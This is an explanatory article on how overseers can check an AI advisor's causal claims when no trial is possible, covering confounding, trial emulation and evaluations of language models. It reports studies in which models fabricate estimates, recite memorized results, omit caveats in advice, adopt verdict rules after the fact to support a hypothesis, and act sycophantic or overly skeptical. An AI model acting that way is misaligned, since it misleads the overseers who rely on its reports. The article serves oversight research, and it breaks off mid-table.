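# Checking an AI advisor's causal claims when no experiment can be run

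## Why observed data cannot settle a causal claim

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with what an intervention would change, such as whether a drug prevents deaths or a training programme raises earnings. AI systems make causal claims when they recommend a drug, a treatment rule or a policy. An AI system in that role is an advisor, and the person or body that decides whether to act on its recommendation is the overseer. The overseer would normally want a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so that the two groups differ at the outset only by luck. If the advisor recommends a drug and nobody can run the trial, the overseer is left with an observational study, in which people took the drug or went without it for their own reasons or their doctors'.

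*Why we need observational studies to evaluate the effectiveness of health care* (Black, 1996) catalogues most of the reasons why medical trials are not run. Some are ethical. Black thought it most unlikely that an ethics committee in an industrialised country would let researchers randomly allocate patients to intensive care or an ordinary ward. *Observational studies* (Mariani and Pêgo-Fernandes, 2014) gives the example that nobody may assign people to smoke to see who develops lung cancer. Other trials would need too many people or take too long. A trial of whether infants' sleeping position prevents sudden infant death would have needed a few hundred thousand babies because the deaths are so rare, and artificial hips take ten to fifteen years to show whether they work loose. Doctors can also block a trial that they agree is necessary. In 1991 most gynaecologists and urologists in one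 London region wanted a trial of surgery for stress incontinence, but none would take part because each believed in their own way of operating.

Political obstacles often prevent experiments on national policy. The people who ran Britain's health service did not want researchers to study its new internal market, so the evidence came from a few observational studies, mostly with retrospective comparison groups. A policy that reaches a whole country at once also leaves no untreated group within that country for comparison.

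Black was arguing against the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who had told a conference in 1993 that observational methods "provide no useful means of assessing the value of a therapy." Black replied that some treatments need no trial, such as penicillin for bacterial infection or insulin for diabetes, because their effects are so dramatic that no hidden difference between patients could plausibly account for them. Moderate effects are harder to judge. If a drug appears to cut deaths by a third, something else might have caused the drop. Black also conceded that money, persuasion or larger trials could in theory remove several of the obstacles to running a trial. The overseer should therefore question a claim that no trial is possible before accepting it.

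### Potential outcomes, confounding and causal graphs

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a person under each treatment, whether or not the person received it. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) recounts that Jerzy Neyman developed the idea for experiments and Donald Rubin extended it to nonexperimental data. If Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the causal effect in a population is the difference between their averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives the example of a heart transplant for twenty members of Zeus's family. Zeus himself would die with the transplant and live without it. Ten of the twenty would die if all of them had the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the effect in this population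 is zero, even though the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

Only an invented table can show both outcomes for the same person. In life Zeus either gets the heart or does not, and the other outcome never occurs. In 1986 Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A bigger dataset does not ease the problem, because each extra person adds one observed outcome and one that nobody could observe. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) makes this point and gives it as the reason why machine learning alone cannot resolve a causal question.

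An analyst also has to specify which effect they mean. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, as distinct from the number it reports. "The effect of aspirin" is too vague to be an estimand. The effect of taking 150 mg of aspirin by mouth every day for five years, compared with taking none, is almost specific enough, but it still needs an outcome and a population.

Confounding arises when treatment and outcome share a cause. Suppose firefighters die at a lower rate than other workers. The job may not be the reason, since physical fitness both helps people get hired as firefighters and helps them live longer. If the data contain no measure of fitness, then fitness is an unmeasured confounder.

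To get from records to an effect, most observational studies assume unconfoundedness: among people alike on the recorded variables, treatment is as good as random. Imbens and Xu's example is a job-training programme. The assumption there is that, among men of the same age, schooling, race, marital status and past earnings, knowing who joined the programme reveals nothing about what each would have earned without it. In symbols, with W for treatment and X for the recorded variables, W is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given X. Then

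E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = Σₓ { E[Y | W=1, X=x] − E[Y | W=0, X=x] } · Pr(X=x)

The left side of the equation includes outcomes that nobody observed, but the right side can be computed from the records if each kind of person includes both treated and untreated people. Statisticians call an effect identified when the assumptions and unlimited data would together determine a single value for it, as they do here. Without unconfoundedness, an analyst can still compute the right side, very precisely if the dataset is large, but it may not equal the left.

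A causal graph shows such assumptions as a drawing. An arrow means that one variable may directly cause another, and a missing arrow means that it has no direct effect on anyone. Hernán and Robins draw one for cigarette lighters and lung cancer, with an arrow from smoking to carrying a lighter, another from smoking to cancer, and none from carrying a lighter to cancer. People who carry lighters still get lung cancer more often, because more of them smoke, but among non-smokers, carrying a lighter does not predict cancer.

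Observed data alone cannot determine the structure of a causal graph. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes the standard practice, in which experts specify that structure using their judgment. If the graph is wrong, even careful adjustment can introduce bias. Adapting another of Hernán and Robins's examples, suppose that exercise has no effect on cervical cancer. Health-conscious women exercise more and also have more Pap smears. A precancerous lesion makes both a smear and a later cancer more likely. Exercise and cancer share no cause, so a plain comparison correctly finds no effect. But among women who had the smear, those who aren't health-conscious are more likely to have a lesion, so the inactive women get more cancer and exercise looks protective. Because the smear correlates with both exercise and cancer,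 as a confounder would, an analyst following the traditional statistical rule would have adjusted for it.

### Two worlds with the same records

In a hypothetical example, a hospital system has records on 10,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom took a drug. Within a year, 5% of those who took it died, compared with 8% of those who didn't, a risk ratio of 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625. The advisor recommends the drug for everyone.

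In world A there is no confounding. Apart from the drug, the two groups were alike in everything that affects survival, and the drug saves 3 patients in every 100.

In world B the drug does nothing. What matters is frailty, which nobody recorded. Frail patients die at a rate of 12% and robust patients at 2%, with the drug or without it. Doctors are reluctant to prescribe it to the frail, who make up 30% of the treated but 60% of the untreated. The death rates come out as follows:

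- treated: 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%
- untreated: 0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 2% = 7.2% + 0.8% = 8%

| Deaths | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 5,000 treated, as recorded | 250 | 250 |
| Among the 5,000 untreated, as recorded | 400 | 400 |
| Among the treated, had they gone without the drug | 400 | 250 |
| Among the untreated, had they taken it | 250 | 400 |
| If all 10,000 took the drug | 500 | 650 |
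| If none did | 800 | 650 |

The recorded deaths are identical in worlds A and B. The worlds differ only in the deaths that would have followed the opposite choice, and the value of the advice depends entirely on those deaths. Following the advice prevents 300 deaths in world A and none in world B.

More patients would not help. With 10,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.54 to 0.73. With a million, it runs from 0.62 to 0.63 in both worlds, although the true causal risk ratio in world B is 1. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the error in world B comes from the uneven split of frail patients between the groups. Random assignment would have distinguished the worlds. It puts about 45% frail patients in each group, so in world B both groups die at a rate of 6.5%, while in world A the rates are still 5% and 8%.

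Recording frailty would also have exposed world B, since frail patients die at the same rate with and without the drug, and so do robust ones. But a sceptic can then build another world B inside each of those groups, out of something else that the records lack. Hernán and Robins hold that no number of recorded variables puts an end to this, and their reason is a logical one. To verify unconfoundedness, somebody would have to compare the death rate of the untreated with the rate that similar treated patients would have had without the drug, and no dataset contains the second number. (A formal theorem, which belongs with the methods of proof, shows that such pairs of worlds are the normal case.)

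Real records include a case close to world B. Bjørk, Rentsch and colleagues (2025), in *Polypharmacy's Association With Mortality*, followed all 95,057 Danes aged 65 or over who moved into nursing homes between 2015 and 2021. Residents on antidementia drugs had about half the odds of dying within a year. Adjusting for other illnesses moved the odds ratio further from 1, from 0.54 to 0.48 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.49). Bjørk and colleagues call the association paradoxical and do not attribute it to the drugs. They suggest that people who enter a home because of dementia are less close to death than people who enter because they are frail, and that doctors prescribe less to the frailest. The register held no detailed measure of frailty, so this explanation is untested. An advisor that used the same register without considering such an explanation could have reported a very precise life-saving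 effect.

### What the overseer gets to inspect

Some advisors repeat published findings, from memory or from documents they retrieve, and supply a claim, a causal story and perhaps citations. The overseer can look up whether the cited study exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it was a trial or an observational study. The overseer can then examine the study itself, using whatever methods and data were published. The advisor's causal story adds little evidence. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that language models produce fluent, plausible causal claims that the evidence does not support, and that their performance drops sharply when a test blocks memorized patterns. It proposes scoring the model's causal pathway, step by step, against a fixed sequence of assertions in a graph of medical knowledge.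 This can catch an invented step but cannot show whether the studies behind the graph came from world A or world B.

Other advisors analyse data themselves and can give the overseer much more material. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a system that has run more than 100 analyses a month at Netflix since June 2026. A person writes the plan. The system then produces a specification, diagnostics, a code notebook that anyone can rerun, and a report from a second AI role, the critic, which looks for flaws. For medical records, *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) proposes adding results on made-up patients whose data are designed to break the assumptions, so that the overseer can see whether the code detects this.

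A polished report may have no calculation behind it, so it matters that the code can be run again. Chou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten synthetic datasets whose true effects they knew, giving it an analysis plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file. It made up estimates that bore no relation to the truth. The same model inside the full workflow recovered the true effect in nine of the ten. In a real Netflix analysis, the model on its own ran a defensible regression and wrote it up well, but the workflow's estimate was a quarter as large. The workflow's critic had noticed that almost nobody in the data was likely to use the new product, so the workflow dropped people with few counterparts in the other group. That also narrowed the population to which the estimate applies, and nobody knows the true effect in either the original population or the narrower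 one.

An advisor may also appear to analyse data while reciting a result it has memorized. Chou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this with a famous job-training experiment whose published effect, $1,794 in yearly earnings, is probably in the model's training data. They resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the earnings of the treated group, so that the true effect changed. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model gave estimates that moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift and were almost never near $1,794. Disguising the data this way therefore prevents recitation, though the model might still recite the figure when it recognises the data. An overseer who suspects this can use the same disguise.

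Although oci-agent is open, it still assumes unconfoundedness. If it ran flawlessly on the data from the 10,000 patients, it would report the same 3-point reduction in deaths in world A and world B.

### What checking can mean

Chou and colleagues write that observational causal inference has no ground truth outside simulations and a few benchmark cases, so they fall back on process audits and human oversight. An overseer without ground truth can still check four things, each of which bears differently on the two worlds.

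A proof can establish beyond doubt that "the drug prevents 3 deaths in 100" follows from the records together with the assumption of unconfoundedness. The proof is equally valid in world B, where that assumption is false.

The overseer can also look for observable consequences of confounding. If frailty explains the result, the drug should also appear to prevent other misfortunes of frail people that no drug could affect, and the records may show whether it does. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) calls this assessing unconfoundedness, which is weaker than testing it, because the assumption is "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions". Finding such an apparent effect can seriously weaken the advisor's claim, but finding none does not rule out confounders that the comparison misses.

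Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, asks how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion changes, and objects to debates that treat it as either defensible or not. World B needs a hidden trait that multiplies the risk of death by six and is twice as common among the untreated. Such a trait is easy to believe in when doctors recorded almost nothing about the patients, but harder to believe in after adjustment for age, diagnoses and past hospital stays. The E-value is a standard measure of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an observed association. People who know the disease must still judge whether a trait that strong exists.

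The last of the four is the past record, which is how often the same method or advisor turned out right when somebody later ran the experiment. Only this one compares answers with the truth, but it does so for other questions. A trial was possible for all of those questions, and a method that did well on them may do worse on rare harms, distant outcomes and national policies, where the overseer needs it most.

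## Checking the advisor's analysis from question to verdict

An overseer has to find an assumption before they can test it. The analysis behind a recommendation such as "give this drug to everyone with the disease" goes from a question to data, a design, an estimate and finally a verdict, which is the plain-language conclusion. An early mistake can remain even if every later step is done correctly, because an analyst can do flawless statistics on the wrong patients. For the drug that half of the 10,000 hospital patients took, the overseer should have the following in writing.

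| Stage | What to see in writing | For the hospital drug |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The estimand: population, treatments, outcome and time span | One-year deaths if every patient started the drug at diagnosis, compared with one-year deaths if none did |
| Data | Where the records come from, whom they omit and what they fail to measure | Prescriptions rather than pills swallowed; no measure of frailty |
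| Design | The trial that the study imitates, and the assumptions that stand in for randomization | Treatment as good as random among patients of the same age with the same diagnoses |
| Estimate | The result with its interval, every other analysis the advisor ran, and the code | A risk ratio of 0.625 (0.54 to 0.73), beside all the alternative versions |
| Verdict | The rule that turns estimates into a conclusion, and the date of its writing | "Recommend the drug only if the whole interval lies below 0.9" |

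The code belongs on the list because written descriptions leave out too much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published sociology paper. From the written methods alone, each agent exactly matched at most about 1% of the coefficients, although both got the sign and significance right for more than two thirds. With the original code, both matched all of them. Much of the gap came from small decisions that neither the paper nor its supplement described, such as how to treat incomes coded as "no answer".

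### Writing down the trial that nobody ran

Target trial emulation defines the question and the study design together. The analyst writes the protocol for a randomized trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as the records allow. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (Hansford, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to at least the 1950s and the current template to a 2016 article by Hernán and Robins.

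Suppose that patients with some disease return for a check-up six months after diagnosis, and that doctors decide then whether to start a drug. The protocol might read:

- **Eligibility:** adults who attend the six-month check-up and have never taken the drug.
- **Treatments compared:** starting the drug at the check-up, or not starting it.
- **Assignment:** by chance in the trial. The emulation assumes instead that the choice was as good as random among patients alike in age, diagnoses and past hospital stays.
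- **Follow-up:** from the check-up until death or six months later.
- **Outcome:** death from any cause.
- **Causal contrast:** the effect of starting the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it.
- **Analysis:** the difference in risk of death, adjusted for the variables listed under assignment.

Starting follow-up at the wrong time can create a large spurious effect. Suppose the drug is useless. Of 10,000 newly diagnosed patients, 1,000 die before the check-up. The other 9,000 attend, and doctors start the drug in 4,500 of them, effectively at random. Over the next six months, 10% of each group die: 450 patients on the drug and 450 off it.

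An analyst who has not written a protocol may count from diagnosis and compare everyone who ever took the drug with everyone who never did. All 1,000 early deaths then fall in the untreated group, since those patients died before anyone could prescribe the drug:

- ever treated: 450 deaths among 4,500 patients, or 10%
- never treated: 1,000 + 450 deaths among 5,500 patients, or 26.4%

The risk ratio is 0.10 / 0.264 = 0.38, so a useless drug appears to prevent more than 60% of deaths. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because the definition of the treated group guarantees that its members survive the first six months. Adjusting for age or illness does not remove the bias, because the two groups were already alike at the check-up. Under the protocol, the analyst counts from the check-up, finds 450 deaths among 4,500 patients in each group, and gets a risk ratio of 1.

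A real trial avoids the error because it enrols people, assigns them to a treatment and starts follow-up on the same day. In an emulation, the overseer can check when patients became eligible, when their treatment group was determined and when follow-up began. If these dates differ, the overseer can ask why. Where patients start a drug at many times, the analyst can emulate a series of trials, one beginning each month, and enrol the patients who are still alive and untreated when each trial begins.

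A protocol cannot correct for variables missing from the records. An analyst could emulate a trial perfectly with the data from world B and still wrongly conclude that the useless drug saves lives. Emulations do, however, tend to agree better with real trials when the data allow the analyst to copy the trial closely.

Many published emulations do not state the protocol. Hansford and colleagues reviewed 200 studies from 2012 to 2022 that explicitly set out to emulate a trial of a medical treatment. Of these, 57% did not describe both the target trial and how they emulated it, and 27% did not specify a causal contrast. In 61 of the studies, the researchers said that a real trial would have been possible, so an advisor's claim that one is impossible may be wrong.

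The review helped prepare the TARGET statement (Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial), a 21-item checklist. An international group that included several of the same researchers published it in September 2025. Authors should identify the study as an emulation, set out the target trial's protocol, and explain how they mapped each part of it to the data. They should also state the assumptions that identify the effect and report how the estimates change under other assumptions and analytic choices. An overseer can require an advisor to fill in the checklist. A completed checklist makes the assumptions easy to find, but an advisor can complete all 21 items for a badly confounded study.

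The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, sets out seven steps for assessing AI models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question, then the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering that question. Next, it assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

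An advisor whose estimate is the only evidence for a life-or-death prescription would rank high on both parts of the risk assessment. But much of the credibility evidence in the guidance is about how well a model's predictions match observed data. A good match cannot settle the advisor's central claim, which is also about outcomes that nobody observed. The guidance is more useful here because it calls for defining the model's use narrowly and planning the assessment before carrying it out.

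Somebody also has to turn the protocol into code. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) tested AI agents on selecting patients for trial emulations from a synthetic hospital database with 1,024 tables. An adapted version of an earlier system, HealthFlow, wrote programs that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt produced all five required outputs correctly. In 23 attempts, the program ran but returned an empty group of patients. The paper's own system, which gives the agent the hospital's local procedures as each step requires them, got 44 of 48 right. An overseer would notice an empty group, but would be less likely to notice some other errors, such as records linked to the wrong patient, unless they compared a sample of the selected patients with their charts.

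### How AI systems handle data and design

An advisor that has no dataset must take any frequencies it uses from its training. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately models reproduce such frequencies, using ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, work, education, spending and crime. One of the 169 tasks is to estimate how likely people of various ages are to have ever used marijuana. A model scores 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey and 0 if they are no closer to it than an uninformed guess. When asked for probabilities directly, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) averaged 41 on tasks with one background variable and 33 on tasks with two to five. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a selection of the harder tasks. Even so, no model did appreciably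 better than giving everyone the population average, which scored 46.

An analyst needs these frequencies to adjust for confounders. A model could have a perfect causal graph but recall the frequencies incorrectly and so compute the wrong effect, possibly even in the wrong direction. All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recall more. An overseer can avoid the problem by rejecting any effect size that the advisor cannot trace to a dataset or a study.

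Having the data is not enough either. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, introduced CausalPitfalls, a test with 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets built around well-known errors. One such error is Simpson's paradox: a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The easiest version of each question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers against a hidden rubric. Three statistics students regraded 150 answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the available points on average. (Another test, CausalReasoningBenchmark, grades the choice of design separately from the calculation.)

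Of the ten models, o4-mini did best, with 41% of the points when it worked directly from the raw data and 43% when it could write and run code. Hints made a bigger difference than code did. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest. Overseers should therefore get a better analysis if they can name the likely confounder, but those who most need an advisor often cannot.

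In a small experiment, Du and colleagues also gave three models data on a drink's health effects under two invented brand names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so its verdict followed neither. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the check takes almost no effort. An overseer can give the variables neutral names, rerun the analysis and see whether the verdict changes.

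*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to a real investigation. In ACED-Repair, one part of the benchmark, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a clinical ward has dropped, and the model has to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments. The simulated worlds include confounders, records that omit part of the system, and controls that improve the reported outcome without improving the real one. The names and stories are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so background knowledge is a poor guide. They accept an answer if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the causal explanation is mostly correct.

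GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable answer in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. When only the fix is scored, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of the worlds, slightly more than the 51% for a script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. When the loss had two independent causes, or a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, no model succeeded more than 6% of the time.

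The models did far better in the other part, ACED-Query, where the question already specifies the comparison or the decision. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% on the main ACED-Query tasks. The two parts differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that current models are better at answering a well-specified causal question than at working out what to investigate. This is a reason for overseers to write the estimand themselves.

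An advisor that cannot experiment is worse off than the models in ACED-Repair, which could try a fix and see whether it worked. Once a model had tried a fix that worked, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. A recommendation can be sound even if its explanation is wrong, so finding a flaw in the explanation removes a reason to believe the recommendation but doesn't show that the recommendation is false.

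### Advice without its caveats

A model that can recognise a weak causal claim may still not mention the weakness when it gives advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) six statistical findings about organisations that use AI. One finding was that labour costs fell by an average of 15% at firms that adopted AI, but those firms may have differed from others in size and industry. None of the six justifies a causal conclusion. Each model received each finding ten times with a request to examine it academically from a causal perspective, and ten times with a request for management advice. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the possibility that the supposed effect was the cause.

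Each model was cautious in 92% to 100% of its responses in the academic setting, but in 7% to 18% in the advisory setting. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a proposal, a plan or a way to explain one to management, and only 1 response in 200 was cautious. In a second experiment, after the models gave their advice, Okumura replied, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." After that, 73% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses and 93% to 100% of the other models' responses were cautious.

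The models could evidently identify the problems once prompted. It is less clear how much the sentence would help in practice. All six findings called for caution, so a model that became cautious about everything would have scored perfectly. The academic request also mentioned causal relationships, so the experiment partly compares models that were asked about causation with models that were not. Okumura singled out the five scenarios only after seeing the results, wrote all the prompts in Japanese and kept to one subject area. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though Okumura's own blind scores for 50 of its responses agreed with the judge's in 90% of cases.

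An AI advisor can also fail by being too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on causal questions that contained traps, with standardized forms of pressure from the user. It found both sycophancy, the tendency to give way to what a user seems to want, and excessive skepticism. Claude Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims at the simplest level, which concerns associations. On counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 scored 55 points below the much older GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because it would not commit to an answer.

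Chang's remedy is Recursive Causal Audit, in which a judge that does not know the right answers checks whether the model's answer follows from its reasoning, whether that reasoning is consistent, and whether the user's hints determined the answer. The audit made models more useful and safer without retraining, and Chang infers that much of the trouble lies in how models respond to pressure rather than in missing causal knowledge. However, the audit cannot detect a false premise, such as unconfoundedness in world B.

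An overseer should therefore ask the advisor explicitly about causation, preferably in a new session that contains no request for a plan. They can also ask the same question about a claim that randomized trials have already confirmed. If the advisor hedges just as much about that claim, the overseer can learn little from its caveats about the claim at hand.

### The same estimates, opposite verdicts

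Even when the estimates are reasonable, the verdict may not follow from them. The best evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that greater immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits and state pensions. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis. The share of each team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

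Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code and Codex, again with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times independently. In each run the agent had to write a research plan before analysing anything. It then ran the analysis, tabulated the effects and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

With neutral instructions, the agents behaved much like the human teams. Codex produced about 18 estimates per run and Claude Code about 53, compared with an average of 16 in a random sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most confidence intervals included zero, and the agents' estimates resembled the human ones for most outcomes. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3.

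In a new set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed some of their methods, but each one's average estimate hardly moved (from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations). Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, differences that chance could easily produce. The human teams with anti-immigration views had reported somewhat more negative effects than the neutral teams (−0.013 against −0.001).

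Alizadeh and colleagues got a very different result with a more direct instruction, which told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly below zero | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
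| Runs with the verdict "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, although the change in its estimates was within the margin of error. Anyone who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

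Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a rule for how the estimates would determine the verdict. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's plans included such a rule, for instance requiring that at least four of six coefficients be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs ended in a verdict of support. When the agent was told to seek support, 12 plans contained no rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support.

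The missing rules cannot explain every verdict of support, though. Eighteen runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. In one run, the test required by the agent's own main specification was not significant, and the agent relied on a looser count instead. In another, it adopted a new criterion after the fact, on the grounds that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. A rule gave little protection when the agent wrote it after receiving the instruction and also decided whether to follow it.

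The result comes from one hypothesis and two agents, one of which barely reacted. The neutral prompt also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have kept the number of supportive verdicts low at the start. Nobody told the human teams to seek support, so we don't know whether they would have done the same. Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret Claude Code's behaviour as deception, and it did roughly what the instruction asked. But an overseer who received only the final report could not have known about that instruction, so overseers should ask for the advisor's full prompt along with its code.

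### Fixing the rule beforehand

Before anyone sees the estimates, the overseer should write a rule for which estimates lead to which verdict, or have someone with no stake in the answer write it. The overseer should then apply the rule to the table of results without relying on the advisor's summary. Even a rule written in advance can favor the hypothesis. When Codex was told to seek support, it more often chose rules that would accept either of two coefficients (in 5 runs, up from 1), which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass without lowering any threshold.

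Preregistration is the established form of this commitment. Before collecting data, researchers file a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, exclusions, outcome measures and analysis plan. This is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result reaches statistical significance. Preregistration is still uncommon in the kind of study an advisor would rely on. Hansford and colleagues reviewed 200 trial emulations and found that only 20 reported prospective registration.

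Preregistration also works less well for existing records. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that preregistration's protection depends on the data not yet existing when the researcher commits to a plan. A hospital's records already exist, so an advisor with access to them could run hundreds of analyses and then file a plan for the one with the most convenient result. If the overseer controls the records, they can release the treatments and background variables first and hold back the outcomes until the plan is on file. They can't do this with public data, and the advisor may also know published results based on that data from its training.

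Thomas and colleagues address a related problem that arises when a language model produces the data. For example, an advisor might have a model rate patients' frailty from doctors' notes, then reword the prompt until the ratings give the desired answer. They propose committing to the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody can have tuned the prompt to suit that model. They tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models had to classify whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, were AI-generated. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, about 73% of the combinations that had produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next, so roughly a quarter of the false effects would still have got through. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, 6 of 7 failed.

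Sometimes the data turn out to have a problem that nobody foresaw, such as miscoded dates of death, and following the original rule exactly would be foolish. The advisor should then report the verdicts under both the original and revised rules and explain the change, so that the overseer can judge whether the reason for it would have been convincing if the results had gone the other way.

A rule about estimates cannot fix a flaw in the study design that produced them. If the overseer of the hospital drug had required in advance that the whole interval lie below 0.9, the drug would have passed in both world A and world B.

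## Checking that the conclusion follows from the assumptions

An advisor that computes a drug's effect from observational records has to use its assumptions to convert a quantity that nobody observed, such as the death rate if every patient took the drug, into one that the records contain. An overseer can find out whether this mathematical step has a proof by using a causal graph and a precise statement of the effect, without any data.

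Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, set out the problem in this form. In the notation now standard, P(y | do(w)) is the probability of outcome y if somebody gave treatment w to the whole population, whereas P(y | w) is the frequency of y among people who happened to get w. The question is whether the graph and the records identify the effect. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to exhibit two models that share a graph and produce the same records but differ in the effect. Worlds A and B are such a pair, for a graph in which unrecorded frailty may affect both the prescription and death. (An arrow only permits an influence, so world A fits that graph too.)

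### Back doors and front doors

The most common proof uses the back-door criterion. A path between treatment and outcome is any chain of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment. An open back-door path creates an association that the treatment did not cause. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. In that case the path is already blocked there, and adjusting for the variable, or for one of its consequences, can open it.

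A set of recorded variables X satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains no consequence of the treatment. Then

P(y | do(w)) = Σₓ P(y | w, x) · P(x)

This is the same adjustment that unconfoundedness justifies, but the analyst no longer has to judge directly whether potential outcomes are independent of treatment. A computer can check the criterion on a graph of any size.

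Suppose the hospital had recorded frailty. The only back-door path runs drug ← frailty → death, and adjusting for frailty blocks it. Frail patients make up 45% of all 10,000, so in world B the formula gives:

- if everyone took the drug: 0.45 × 12% + 0.55 × 2% = 6.5%
- if nobody did: 0.45 × 12% + 0.55 × 2% = 6.5%

The apparent benefit of 3 points disappears, because the formula uses the same share of frail patients for both treatments.

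If nobody recorded the confounder, the front-door criterion sometimes still gives an answer. It needs a recorded variable M through which the treatment has its entire effect. No back-door path between treatment and M may be open, and the treatment must block every back-door path between M and the outcome. Then

P(y | do(w)) = Σₘ P(m | w) · Σ_w′ P(y | w′, m) · P(w′)

In an invented example, half the patients receive an antibiotic. It can affect survival only by clearing an infection, and doctors prescribe it less often to frail patients.

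| | Infection cleared | Deaths if cleared | Deaths if not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the antibiotic | 80% | 5% | 9% |
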